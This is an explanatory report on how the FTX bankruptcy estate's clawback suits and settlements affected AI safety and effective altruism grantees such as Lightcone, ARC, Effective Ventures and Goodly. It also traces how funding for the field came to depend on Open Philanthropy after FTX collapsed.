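# How the recovery of FTX grants affected funding for AI safety and effective altruism

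## Why FTX's bankruptcy estate could demand charitable grants back

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019 and ran until it collapsed in November 2022. Through a charity, the FTX Foundation, he and a few colleagues gave money to causes connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. One of those causes was AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. By the time FTX failed, many of the organisations it had funded had already spent the money or promised it to staff and contractors. The new managers of the bankrupt companies then asked for the money back.

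Much of the money came from the Future Fund, the foundation's grant programme for long-term risks, including AI. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. At the end of June 2022, it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Some of this went out through regranting, in which the fund gave chosen individuals budgets to make grants on its behalf. FTX's recipients in and around AI included Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, and the Goodly Institute, a nonprofit whose dispute with the estate led to a detailed ruling on these grants.

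The exchange failed within days. A run on deposits exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts (Grigera Naón, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, 2026). FTX and its affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. New management ran the bankrupt companies, known together as the FTX estate, on behalf of customers and other creditors. A repayment plan took effect on 3 January 2025, and the FTX Recovery Trust then took over the estate's lawsuits and payments.

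Grantees lost the grants they had hoped for in later years and suffered from the association with a fraud. The estate's demands were a separate problem because they concerned money that the charities still had or had already spent.

### How a gift becomes recoverable

In a clawback, a bankruptcy estate recovers money that the company paid out before it failed. Clawbacks exist because a company that gives money away when it cannot pay its debts is in effect giving away its creditors' money. A court can therefore undo certain payments, called fraudulent transfers, even if the recipient did nothing wrong.

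The estate must first show that the money belonged to the bankrupt company, or "debtor". The test is whether the money would have been part of the estate if nobody had transferred it before the bankruptcy. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* applied this test to the Goodly grants in 2026. There is little to dispute when a company pays a supplier from its own account, but ownership mattered a great deal for FTX's charitable gifts because the FTX Foundation was a separate legal entity that never entered bankruptcy.

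Next, the estate must show that the payment fits one of two categories. An actual fraudulent transfer is a payment that the debtor made with intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. Only the payer's intent matters, so the claim can succeed even if the recipient was innocent. Direct evidence of such intent is rare, and courts usually infer it from the circumstances, as the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order* in the estate's suit against Neil Patel, a marketing contractor, explains. A constructive fraudulent transfer requires no bad intent, but the debtor must have been insolvent when it paid and must have received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return.

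A donation meets the value condition almost by definition. The rule exists to protect creditors, and a paper on AI risk, however good, adds nothing to the money available to repay depositors. This weakens an argument some grantees thought they could make, that FTX's former managers evidently valued research on AI risk, so a charity that carried out the research gave them something they wanted.

Most grants were also recent enough for the estate to claim. The main federal rule covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and the Bankruptcy Code also lets an estate use state law, which in Delaware generally reaches back four years. The Future Fund made all its grants in 2022, so they all fell within both periods. In a discussion thread that Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, started about the estate's settlement with the charity Effective Ventures, one commenter judged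 the claims over 2018 payments much weaker than those over 2022 payments. The 2018 payments were outside the four-year limit, and it was less clear that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, was insolvent that early. The estate dropped its claims to the 2018 and 2019 money as part of that settlement.

An innocent recipient's usual defence is section 548(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets someone who took a payment in good faith keep it to the extent that they gave the debtor value in return. A firm that sold FTX $100,000 worth of servers for $100,000, without knowing of the fraud, could keep the money. A charity that received a $100,000 grant may have acted in equally good faith, but it gave FTX nothing of value in return. Having spent the grant on the work the donor wanted does not help the charity either, because any debt to the estate does not depend on still having the money.

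### The charitable exemption and money received second-hand

A 1998 US law, the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act, shields a gift to a charity or church from recovery in bankruptcy if the gift is no more than 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or if it is larger but consistent with the donor's past giving. The Act covers only gifts by individuals, so it did not protect FTX's grants, which came from companies and a foundation.

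Habryka has argued that treating foundations and corporations as natural persons under the Act would have been a substantial improvement. Another commenter replied that this would not have protected FTX's grantees, because the Act only blocks claims of constructive fraud. The estate can still recover a gift if the debtor intended to defraud creditors, so it could have challenged even a gift from Bankman-Fried's personal funds.

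The same commenter raised another difficulty with extending the Act to companies. Under a percentage rule, a person's income limits how much they can give away. Companies vary far more, so a formula would have to suit both a grocery chain with huge sales and thin margins and a technology firm with lower sales and wide margins. A shorter look-back period for charities also has problems. The payments to Lightcone all fell within about seven months of 2022, and a very short window would reward an owner who saw failure coming and hurried money out to favoured causes. These objections seem sound. Some reform might still help, but any reform generous enough to protect grants on the Future Fund's scale would take a large sum from defrauded customers.

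Organisations and individuals who received FTX money through an intermediary, such as Effective Ventures, were somewhat better protected. Section 550(b) of the Code protects a later recipient who took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that the original payment was voidable. A direct recipient must have given value to the debtor, but section 550(b) requires only that the later recipient took "for value", which could include work done for the intermediary. A researcher who carried out a project under contract with a regranting charity could argue this more easily than someone who received a plain gift from the same charity.

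When the estate asked the court to approve the Effective Ventures settlement, it acknowledged that recipients of regrants might have additional defences, and that suing many small recipients would cost more than it was worth. A commenter in the Habryka thread thought the remark about defences probably referred to section 550(b), but also pointed out that lawyers routinely mention such possibilities when they want a judge to approve a deal. The cost of litigation probably protected people with small regrants better than any such defence.

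### FTX Recovery Trust v. Goodly Institute

The Goodly Institute, which operates as Goodly Labs, received $500,000 on 8 March 2022 and another $185,000 on 17 October 2022, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy. The estate sued it on 8 November 2024, and the Trust later took over the case. Goodly asked the court to dismiss the whole complaint. On 27 February 2026, Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware allowed the fraudulent transfer claims to proceed but dismissed the unjust enrichment claim.

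This was a ruling on the pleadings, not a final judgment. At that stage a judge must assume the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they could plausibly make the defendant liable. The Trust had not yet had to prove anything, and the order did not require Goodly to pay.

Goodly mainly argued that the bankrupt companies had never given it any money. The complaint itself named the foundation as the "Transferor" and described the funds as the foundation's. Goodly's argument had precedent in *NewStarcom* (2020), where the federal appeals court above the Delaware court held that a transfer by a company outside the bankruptcy does not create fraudulent transfer liability.

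The Trust replied that the money had always belonged to the debtors, and that the foundation was their "alter ego", separate only on paper. Judge Owens found enough in the complaint to support both arguments. The complaint alleged that Bankman-Fried and his inner circle controlled the foundation as well as the companies, and funded it mainly with Alameda money that they had mixed with customer deposits. The foundation stopped operating when FTX collapsed. Each of the two payments left the debtors, passed through the foundation and reached Goodly on the same day. The judge accepted that these steps could amount to a single transaction, and distinguished *NewStarcom* because the complaint in that case contained no facts suggesting that the debtor's own assets had moved.

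Some of this could still fail at trial. The judge found it unclear whether the March payment had come directly from a debtor's bank account, as the Trust claimed in its briefs. She also assumed, only for this motion, that an estate may use the alter ego theory to bring money into its reach, and Goodly reserved the right to contest that. Whether the foundation was separate from FTX may also affect Goodly's defences, though the order does not discuss this. If it was separate, Goodly resembles a second-hand recipient and can try to use section 550(b). If it was FTX's alter ego, Goodly took the money directly from the debtors and has to show that it gave them value.

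Goodly also argued that the complaint failed to connect these particular grants to the fraud. An estate has to explain how a payment advanced the fraud, and it is not enough that the company made the payment while the fraud was going on. The Trust argued that donations made Bankman-Fried look like a benefactor. Judge Owens thought it easy to see how that image helped to hide the fraud and attract investors and business partners, whose money he allegedly hoped would cover the shortfall in the accounts. She accepted that charitable gifts can serve a legitimate business purpose but found no facts in the complaint to suggest that these had.

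That reasoning could apply to almost any of the foundation's grantees, not just Goodly, because almost any grant improved its founder's image. Even a grantee that might otherwise have relied on an exemption limited to constructive fraud could face the same allegation of actual fraud. A court hearing evidence might require stronger proof. A research grant that no investor had heard of did less for Bankman-Fried's reputation than a well-publicised one, and a grantee could try to show this. But the judge considered the combined effect of the donations, and under that approach the obscurity of any one grant matters little.

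The judge dismissed the Trust's claim for unjust enrichment but gave the Trust 30 days to seek permission to amend it. Under Delaware law the Trust had to show, among other things, an "absence of justification" for Goodly's keeping the money, which usually means some wrongdoing or mistake at the time of the payment. The complaint contained no facts to suggest that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything improper in accepting the donation. The dismissal did not reduce the amount at stake, since the Trust was seeking the same $685,000 under its surviving claims. Goodly's innocence was enough to defeat the unjust enrichment claim, which depends on fairness, but was irrelevant to whether the Trust had stated a claim for fraudulent transfer.

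### The November 2024 deadline

The estate sued Goodly three days before the second anniversary of the bankruptcy because its time to sue was running out. US bankruptcy law ordinarily gives an estate two years from the start of a bankruptcy to bring clawback suits. For FTX, that period ended in November 2024, and the estate does not appear to have sought an extension. In most cases, US grantees that the estate had not sued by then were safe from clawback.

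Many grantees had received letters asking for repayment, and some had spent months negotiating, but neither affected the estate's deadline to sue. The estate could meet that deadline only by filing a complaint in court. An estate that writes to a hundred charities and sues three preserves its claims only against those three and any others that agreed to give it more time.

Such tolling agreements, in which a recipient promises not to count a certain period towards the deadline, are the main exception apart from suits already filed. A charity might sign one to avoid an immediate lawsuit and gain time to negotiate. Grantees outside the United States had another reason for caution, since an estate might try to sue under local law. New Zealand, for example, has a six-year limitation period, though its defences are also more favourable to recipients. The cost of hiring foreign lawyers made such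 a suit unlikely for a grant that covered one person's salary.

### Whether the creditors still needed the money

While these suits went on, the estate's finances improved a great deal, partly because of its stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in the company in late 2021 for a 13.5% stake, which shrank as Anthropic raised more money. The bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for $1.34 billion to buyers including the trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and an investment vehicle linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. At the price range for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the shares were worth about $35 billion, according to Grigera Naón. Another buyer, the Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani, reported an even steeper gain. He paid $50 million and valued his holding at $3 billion after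 the listing, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. These later gains belong to the buyers, but the estate's $1.34 billion was still nearly two thousand times what it was seeking from Goodly.

Creditors have done well by the standards of bankruptcy. FTX (2026), the joint name for the Trust and the old trading company, announced a fourth round of payments worth $2.2 billion. After that round, cumulative payouts stood at 96% of claims for customers of the international exchange, 100% for US customers and general creditors, and 120% for small claims. FTX (2026) then announced a fifth round of about $900 million for 31 July. According to Unchained's *FTX to send roughly 900 million to creditors in fifth distribution*, this brought both groups of customers to 105% and general creditors to 103%. The Block's *FTX to distribute roughly $900 million to creditors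 in fifth wave* (2026) puts total payments since 2025 at nearly $10 billion.

These percentages refer to the dollar value of each claim in November 2022, when a bitcoin cost around $16,000. A customer who held one bitcoin on the exchange has a small claim, paid at 120%, and has therefore received about $19,200 but no bitcoin. Many creditors consider this much less than full repayment, and The Block notes criticism of the estate for not returning the assets themselves. The Trust has continued to recover money. In May 2026 the law firm Fenwick & West, former outside counsel to FTX's US business, agreed to pay $54 million to settle claims that it had helped enable the fraud. Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed* reports that a judge trimmed some claims but let the case continue in a suit to recover $1.76 billion paid to the rival exchange Binance.

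A charity facing a demand could point to payouts above 100% and argue that the estate does not need its money. Section 550(a) lets an estate recover payments "for the benefit of the estate", and in a 2020 case the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware took this to mean that a trustee may recover no more than it needs to cover creditors' claims and expenses. Neil Patel and his companies, which had received more than $30 million from FTX for marketing, made this argument. The same court called it premature because payments to creditors were at an early stage, projections could change, and, under the plan, some classes of creditor were expected to receive far less than they were owed.

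It is hard to see what a charity could claim from FTX after returning a grant, though some grantees hoped to recover the money as creditors. A party that returns money after a clawback can sometimes do this, and with general creditors receiving 103%, a charity that succeeded would lose little beyond time and legal fees. Such a claim makes sense for a lender who was repaid too early, because the loan revives when the repayment is undone. A charity made no loan, so FTX would have owed it nothing without the gift.

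The section 550(a) defence is more promising, and it has become stronger since the Patel ruling, because that ruling rested largely on timing and payments are no longer at an early stage. But the estate has been trying to pay more than 105%. The Block gives a target range of 118% to 142% for retail creditors. Until the Trust reaches its targets and deals with the lower-priority classes, it can still argue that a recovered grant would go to somebody with a claim on the money.

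## What grant recipients repaid, set aside and spent on lawyers

By the time a court-appointed examiner reported on the bankruptcy in 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. Its lawyers gave the examiner a list of over 1,200 donations. They had pursued the largest first, then the next-largest, and then worked with a second law firm on the smaller ones. They concluded that the smallest would probably cost more to recover than they were worth. Open Philanthropy (Open Phil), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that has been the largest funder of AI safety, pointed other grantees to these findings in a forum post.

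The $70 million came from charities in general, not just those working on AI safety. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, agreed in November 2023 to return a grant for reporting on biosecurity and pandemics, and Pollard and Randles (2023) reported on Stanford University's return of its FTX gifts. The examiner's total is therefore an upper limit on what AI safety groups had repaid without a lawsuit by that date. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who received two small FTX grants, put FTX's explicitly philanthropic giving at $190 million. If that is roughly right, the estate had recovered a little over a third of it.

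### Recipients that repaid all or most of the money

Much of the total probably came from Effective Ventures (EV), the pair of US and UK charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours and other projects. In late 2023, EV announced that it had paid the estate $26,786,503, all that the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The US charity's share was about $22.54 million, under a settlement that the estate submitted for court approval in November 2023 (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). The UK charity paid the other $4.25 million. If the examiner counted both payments, EV supplied about 38% of the $70 million, and the other recipients paid less than $900,000 each on average.

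Forum users argued over whether EV had really given everything back. Some of this was a misunderstanding. Habryka noticed that the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, put the repayment at only $4.2 million, and another user explained that the Commission had looked only at the UK charity. But the US charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue, so it returned about 89% of all the FTX money it had ever received. EV's announcement was accurate because it referred only to 2022, but a reader could easily miss that.

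According to the same forum thread, most of the US charity's money had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each was for the giving-pledge organisation Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety among other things. A repayment on this scale could have left those budgets far short. EV told donors that it had already secured the money for the repayment and that its projects would not have to contribute anything further.

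EV did not name everyone who paid, but said that all the money either came originally from FTX or was used for the settlement with the original donor's knowledge and approval. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. If he was right, EV's projects were spared, but Open Philanthropy had less money for other grants. Small donors had less to worry about, since new donations would not go to the estate.

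One commenter thought EV had most likely concluded that it had no workable defence for the 2022 money, and had used the settlement to end the older claims as well. The commenter also thought it plausible that EV expected to be better off financially if it went to court, but decided that the damage to its image would outweigh the gain. Both explanations are consistent with the settlement's terms.

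The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI systems aligned with human interests, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. Soon after the collapse, ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it could return it responsibly. The decision was easier for ARC because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 it had returned the grant to the FTX estate, "less legal and administrative expenses".

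The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on risks to humanity's survival, also went through settlement proceedings over returning its FTX funds. BERI reported the outcome on the Effective Altruism Forum because many other grantees might face similar demands, but it gave no amount there.

GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and in May 2022 passed it on to charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024. In return, the charities it had funded with the grant no longer risked having to repay their share.

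EV, ARC and GiveWell could afford to repay because they had cash or donors willing to help. The estate seems to have given ARC and GiveWell modest discounts for costs. An organisation without money had more reason to bargain but also more to lose if talks failed.

### Lightcone's settlement

Lightcone was in that position. The estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality and other defendants on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The Center is a nonprofit that was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, so Lightcone operated as one of its projects and not as a separate charity.

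Lightcone and the estate disagreed about how much FTX had given. The estate claimed nearly $5 million. Habryka said Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants, and that the estate had added a $1 million escrow deposit that FTX had put up on Lightcone's behalf. The related sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. The escrow company then tried to return the deposit to an FTX company, but nobody there answered. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned that money and that he did not know why the estate had not simply collected it.

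Lightcone had spent almost all the grant money by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and a related forum for AI alignment research. Before the lawsuit, it offered the estate about $700,000, apparently out of about $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka said this was more than Lightcone had left unspent or uncommitted when FTX failed, and that the estate rejected it without a counter-offer. A commenter calculated that the offer came to 17.5 cents per dollar of grants, and asked whether the Center for Applied Rationality had offered anything, since Lightcone's own lack of money was a weaker argument if the deal would have released all the defendants. Habryka declined to answer because doing so might have compromised legal privilege.

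Lightcone had also asked its two biggest funders in 2023 for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused. The other funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing liabilities, without specifying whether any of the money was for a settlement.

Open Philanthropy's refusal is understandable if one thinks of a settlement as a grant, because the work was already done and another million dollars would have gone to FTX's creditors without buying more of it. But a funder that wants an organisation to survive has to consider what happens if nobody pays the settlement. Lightcone had run out of cash by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter of that year.

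Lightcone and the FTX estate had settled by the end of 2024, when Lightcone published an appeal for donations. The appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, puts the payment at $1.7 million and describes it as around half of what FTX had given. It is closer to 43% of the $4 million in Habryka's earlier account, and about 35% of the estate's claim. Lightcone spent another 15% of the FTX money on legal fees, or about $600,000 if the grants came to $4 million. The dispute therefore cost Lightcone about $2.3 million, more than three times the offer the estate had rejected. The estate received about $1 million more than that offer, before paying its own lawyers.

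Lightcone did not have $1.7 million, so Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided it as an advance on grants that Lightcone might receive later. When SFF or a similar process recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay only half and count the other half towards the advance. The arrangement ends when the withheld halves total $1.29 million, which takes $2.58 million in recommended grants. Tallinn and SFF's parent do not recoup the remaining $410,000. Lightcone attributes the lower figure to complicated settlement negotiations and to Tallinn's view of what was fair.

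Adding the $1.29 million to the $1.7 million would overstate what AI safety lost. Tallinn's side paid the estate once, and the withheld grants determine how much of that payment Lightcone bears. Tallinn can still give the withheld money to someone else. The field permanently lost the settlement money and the legal fees.

Lightcone very roughly estimates that it had lost two thirds of its 2022 funding because FTX had failed and Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most grants Open Philanthropy recommends, would no longer support it. The advance would absorb another sixth. On these figures, Lightcone lost four times as much from losing those funders as from the repayment, but the repayment halved the one large source of funding it had left.

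Habryka wrote that for a year he had put most of his energy into the legal defence. He had been considering a new research institute to replace Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed, but thought Lightcone was a particularly bad place to start new projects while the estate was suing it. He had also set up a separate nonprofit for future work. The estate sued this nonprofit too, although by Habryka's account it had never done anything except hold the $50 he had deposited in its bank account.

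### The cases still open

The estate filed more complaints six months after suing Lightcone, just before its deadline to sue. On 8 November 2024, it sued both Goodly and Manifold Markets, which runs a website where users bet on future events. It sought $508,000 from Manifold, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024). Manifold had applied to the Future Fund in March 2022 for $500,000 to set up a charitable arm, now called Manifund, which helps donors fund projects in AI safety and other fields.

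In July 2025 the plaintiffs added the charity as a defendant and raised the demand to at least $1,508,000. The case was still unresolved in mid-September 2026, when Manifund's hiring of Alameda's former chief executive drew attention to it (Piancey, 2026, *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*). The demand is about 7.5% of the almost $20 million that Manifund has granted in total. That comparison somewhat overstates the threat to the charity, because Manifold Markets is also a defendant and could pay some or all of any judgment.

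Goodly's case also continued after the February 2026 ruling. Both organisations have faced lawsuits over 2022 grants for longer than the Future Fund existed.

The FTX Recovery Trust has also tried to block a donation to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former trader whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's giving, was owed a bonus in the bankruptcy and wanted $650,000 of it to go to the nonprofit. In January 2026 Judge Owens ruled that the Trust had no credible basis for opposing the donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). Sullivan's *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026) reported that she also said the Trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and that the Trust faced sanctions. The Trust filed notice of an appeal two days after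 the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

This dispute suggests that a charity could not count on the Trust to drop a case just because the sum was small compared with the cost of litigation. However, it was about a former employee's pay, so it sets no precedent for grants.

### Money that nobody could safely spend

A grant could sit unused for a long time before its recipient returned it. ARC kept $1.25 million unspent from late 2022 until it settled with the estate in 2024. It did not return the money immediately because it was unclear how to do so responsibly while the bankruptcy was still developing. ARC also said it might reconsider returning the money if FTX's customers were made whole. Some academics also had difficulty returning grants. In April 2023, the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a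 Reuters report that researchers at leading universities were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

The total amount that recipients held back is unknown, and there is little evidence about it. Of the AI safety organisations discussed here, only ARC announced both that it was keeping its grant as a legal reserve and how much it was keeping. EV's UK charity may also have set money aside. Its annual report for the year that ended in June 2023, several months before EV announced the settlement, recorded the repayment as £3,340,021, so the charity may have treated the money as owed well before the public knew about the deal.

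Other organisations may have kept similar reserves without announcing them, because disclosing the amount would have shown the estate how much they could afford to pay. The lack of announcements is therefore only weak evidence that reserves were rare.

Habryka spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and as he remembers it, every one advised him to wait before answering the estate. They doubted that the estate was ready to settle such claims and warned that it would use anything he told it against Lightcone. The estate later complained in its lawsuit that Lightcone had ignored its messages. Habryka now thinks following the advice was "kind of a mistake". No one can know whether an early reply would have produced a cheaper deal, but the estate settled with EV, GiveWell and dozens of others without going to court.

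Open Phil urged readers of its post about the examiner to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. Organisations that needed new donations could not always keep quiet, because donors wanted to know whether their money would end up with the estate. When Lightcone Infrastructure sought $3 million to $6 million in 2023, it discussed its exposure openly. One commenter feared that this would encourage a lawsuit. Habryka replied that he had thought about it for a few hours, consulted the Center for Applied Rationality and decided to be open anyway. Another commenter appreciated the openness but accepted that other organisations might have good reasons not to do the same.

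Recipients of small grants often knew the least about whether the estate would pursue them. Open Phil knew of many recipients of grants under $50,000 who had received letters from the estate, but it could not tell which grants the estate's lawyers considered too small to pursue. A recipient could hire a lawyer, which might cost a large part of the grant, or wait for the deadline in November 2024.

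Elizabeth received $33,000 in the summer of 2022 and had about a fifth of it left when FTX collapsed. She stopped the project when the rumours began. The only message she received about repayment looked like a scam, so she ignored it. After the deadline passed, everyone she knew was keeping their money and seemed confident that this was fine. She eventually decided that she could not justify keeping money she had neither spent nor earned, and tried to return it.

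She defined "spent" generously, including the taxes due on a grant and, for an acquaintance who had quit her job and moved abroad because of FTX funding, the cost of moving home. A commenter agreed but thought charities should be held to a stricter standard. The commenter reasoned that someone who works for a year on an FTX grant gives up the chance to earn money elsewhere that year. A cancer charity that spends $500,000 of stolen money on cancer research has only done what it exists to do, so repaying the money later leaves it roughly where it would have been without the grant.

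That argument works best for a charity that would have done much the same work on a smaller budget. It is less convincing for one that took on staff, leases or contracts because FTX had offered to pay for them, since it then has to repay the grant with money meant for other work. ARC made a similar point in 2022, calling its own decision "particularly straightforward" and the moral question more complex for organisations that had already spent their grants. In the creditors' favour, a commenter on Lightcone's case observed that the charity at least got some value for its mission out of the money, while FTX's victims got nothing.

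Elizabeth emailed the address the estate had provided for voluntary returns, but months later she had received no reply. She planned to give the money, about $6,000, to the hunger-relief charity Feeding America if the estate didn't answer her public appeal either.

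## Who funded AI safety after FTX, and the dependence on Open Philanthropy

Most of FTX's grantees needed new funding for the next year's work, whether or not they had to repay any of their grants, and few funders besides Open Philanthropy were large enough to provide it. Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but it could not simply take on FTX's grantees as well as its own.

### The pause and the higher bar

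On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It would still honour existing commitments and make some urgent grants. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, expected the pause to last about a month. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) explained that more projects would now compete for the same money, so Open Philanthropy would have to fund a smaller share of them. He also gave two reasons unrelated to FTX. Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because shares in Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded, had dropped, and more people were working on long-term risks.

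Some forum readers thought Open Philanthropy should spend more, at least for a year. One argued that FTX's staff had already vetted the projects FTX funded, that the teams were in place, and that abandoning them would discourage future founders. Another replied that FTX had chosen the projects when money was plentiful, so its approval was weak evidence of their quality, and suggested three-month grants to help the weaker ones close down.

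Open Philanthropy set a new bar for grants by the end of the year. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how staff ranked nearly all the long-term-risk grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders, and divided the list into tiers. They also worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5% annual return after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending 5.5% uses it up in 50. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and fifth-tier grants under certain conditions.

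About 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent grants in these areas, by value, would have made the top four tiers, and about 70% would have made the top five. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% would have passed, which means Open Philanthropy would have turned down almost half of its own recent grants by value, including some to organisations that had never taken money from FTX. He still expected total spending on long-term risks to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

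FTX's grantees could apply to Open Philanthropy for help through a separate form. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited people who had never received money FTX had promised them, and people who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. They had to meet the same rising standard as other applicants, though Open Philanthropy said it would consider the benefits of stability. Five months later, a forum user asked how many grants had resulted, and nobody answered in the thread.

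Another user asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee to cover clawbacks, so that grantees could keep working without worrying about repayment. A staff member did not expect it to. One commenter thought a guarantee might make the estate more likely to sue a charity, because it would know that a rich funder would pay.

Open Philanthropy gave grantees general legal information. Within days of the bankruptcy, its managing counsel, Molly, posted that the process would take years and that she could give legal advice only to her employer. When the estate invited voluntary repayments that December, she warned in *Process for returning FTX funds announced* (2022) that grantees should get a written release of claims in exchange for the money, or they might face a second demand. Her team was also compiling a list of lawyers. She followed the case until the deadline for suits had passed, and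 announced this to grantees in *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (2025).

### Open Philanthropy's share of the money

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its published totals for 2022 and 2023 cover all its causes, including global health and animal welfare, so they can't be compared directly with the later totals.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
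|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | $132M by end of June | none | none | none | none |
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | over $650M, all causes | over $750M, all causes | – | $409M, AI and other catastrophic risks | $1B planned, catastrophic risks |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | $33M | $41M | $35M | $64M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5–6M | $5–6M | $5–6M | $1.2M | $0.7–1.5M |

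Open Philanthropy gave roughly $195 million to long-term risks in general, including AI safety, in 2022, the year FTX collapsed. This estimate combines two figures. Alexander Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, put Open Philanthropy's grants for the year at over $650 million. According to Karnofsky, long-term risks had received about 30% of everything it had allocated by the end of 2022, and the estimate applies that percentage to 2022 alone.

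FTX's comparable giving was probably between $80 million and $132 million. The higher number is the Future Fund's total for the end of June. The lower number is half of the $160 million that the FTX Foundation had given by September 2022. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a forum analysis, guesses that 50% to 80% of that money went to long-term causes. If SFF gave about as much in 2022 as in 2023, Open Philanthropy supplied between 53% and 62% of what these four funders gave. Without FTX, and with the others' giving unchanged, its share would have risen to more than 80%.

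The data for 2025 are better. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million from Coefficient, which is 72% of the roughly $566 million from all the funders it lists with a 2025 figure. About $85 million of Coefficient's money came from a fund for catastrophic risks of every kind, and excluding it lowers the share to 67%. Both percentages are approximate, since Coefficient does not publish every grant and the list omits some smaller donors. Still, three years after FTX failed, AI safety probably depended on Open Philanthropy somewhat more than it had in 2022.

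Neither of the older alternatives had grown enough to change this. SFF gave about the same amount in 2025 as in 2023, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86% of the 2025 money went to AI. The Long-Term Future Fund shrank and then closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers did not blame FTX for the closure, but attributed it partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy.

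### What it meant to depend on one funder

Dependence on Open Philanthropy was visible on the board of Effective Ventures US. In April 2023, *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (Robinson, Ross and Beckstead, 2023) announced that Rebecca Kagan had resigned from the board because she disagreed with the strategy of the Effective Ventures boards. Zachary Robinson and Eli Rose had joined Nicole Ross and Nick Beckstead as trustees. Michael Plant, a forum user, pointed out that Rose worked at Open Philanthropy and that the other three trustees had previously worked there. He called this a "conflict of interest nightmare" for a charity that was meant to balance the interests of the whole movement.

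Another commenter thought it was reasonable to add two people quickly and recruit more widely later, because the board had been too small for a crisis in which some members had to recuse themselves from decisions about FTX. Plant did not accuse any trustee of favouring Open Philanthropy, but a board made up entirely of a donor's current and former staff is badly placed to oppose that donor, and EV had not yet settled with the FTX estate.

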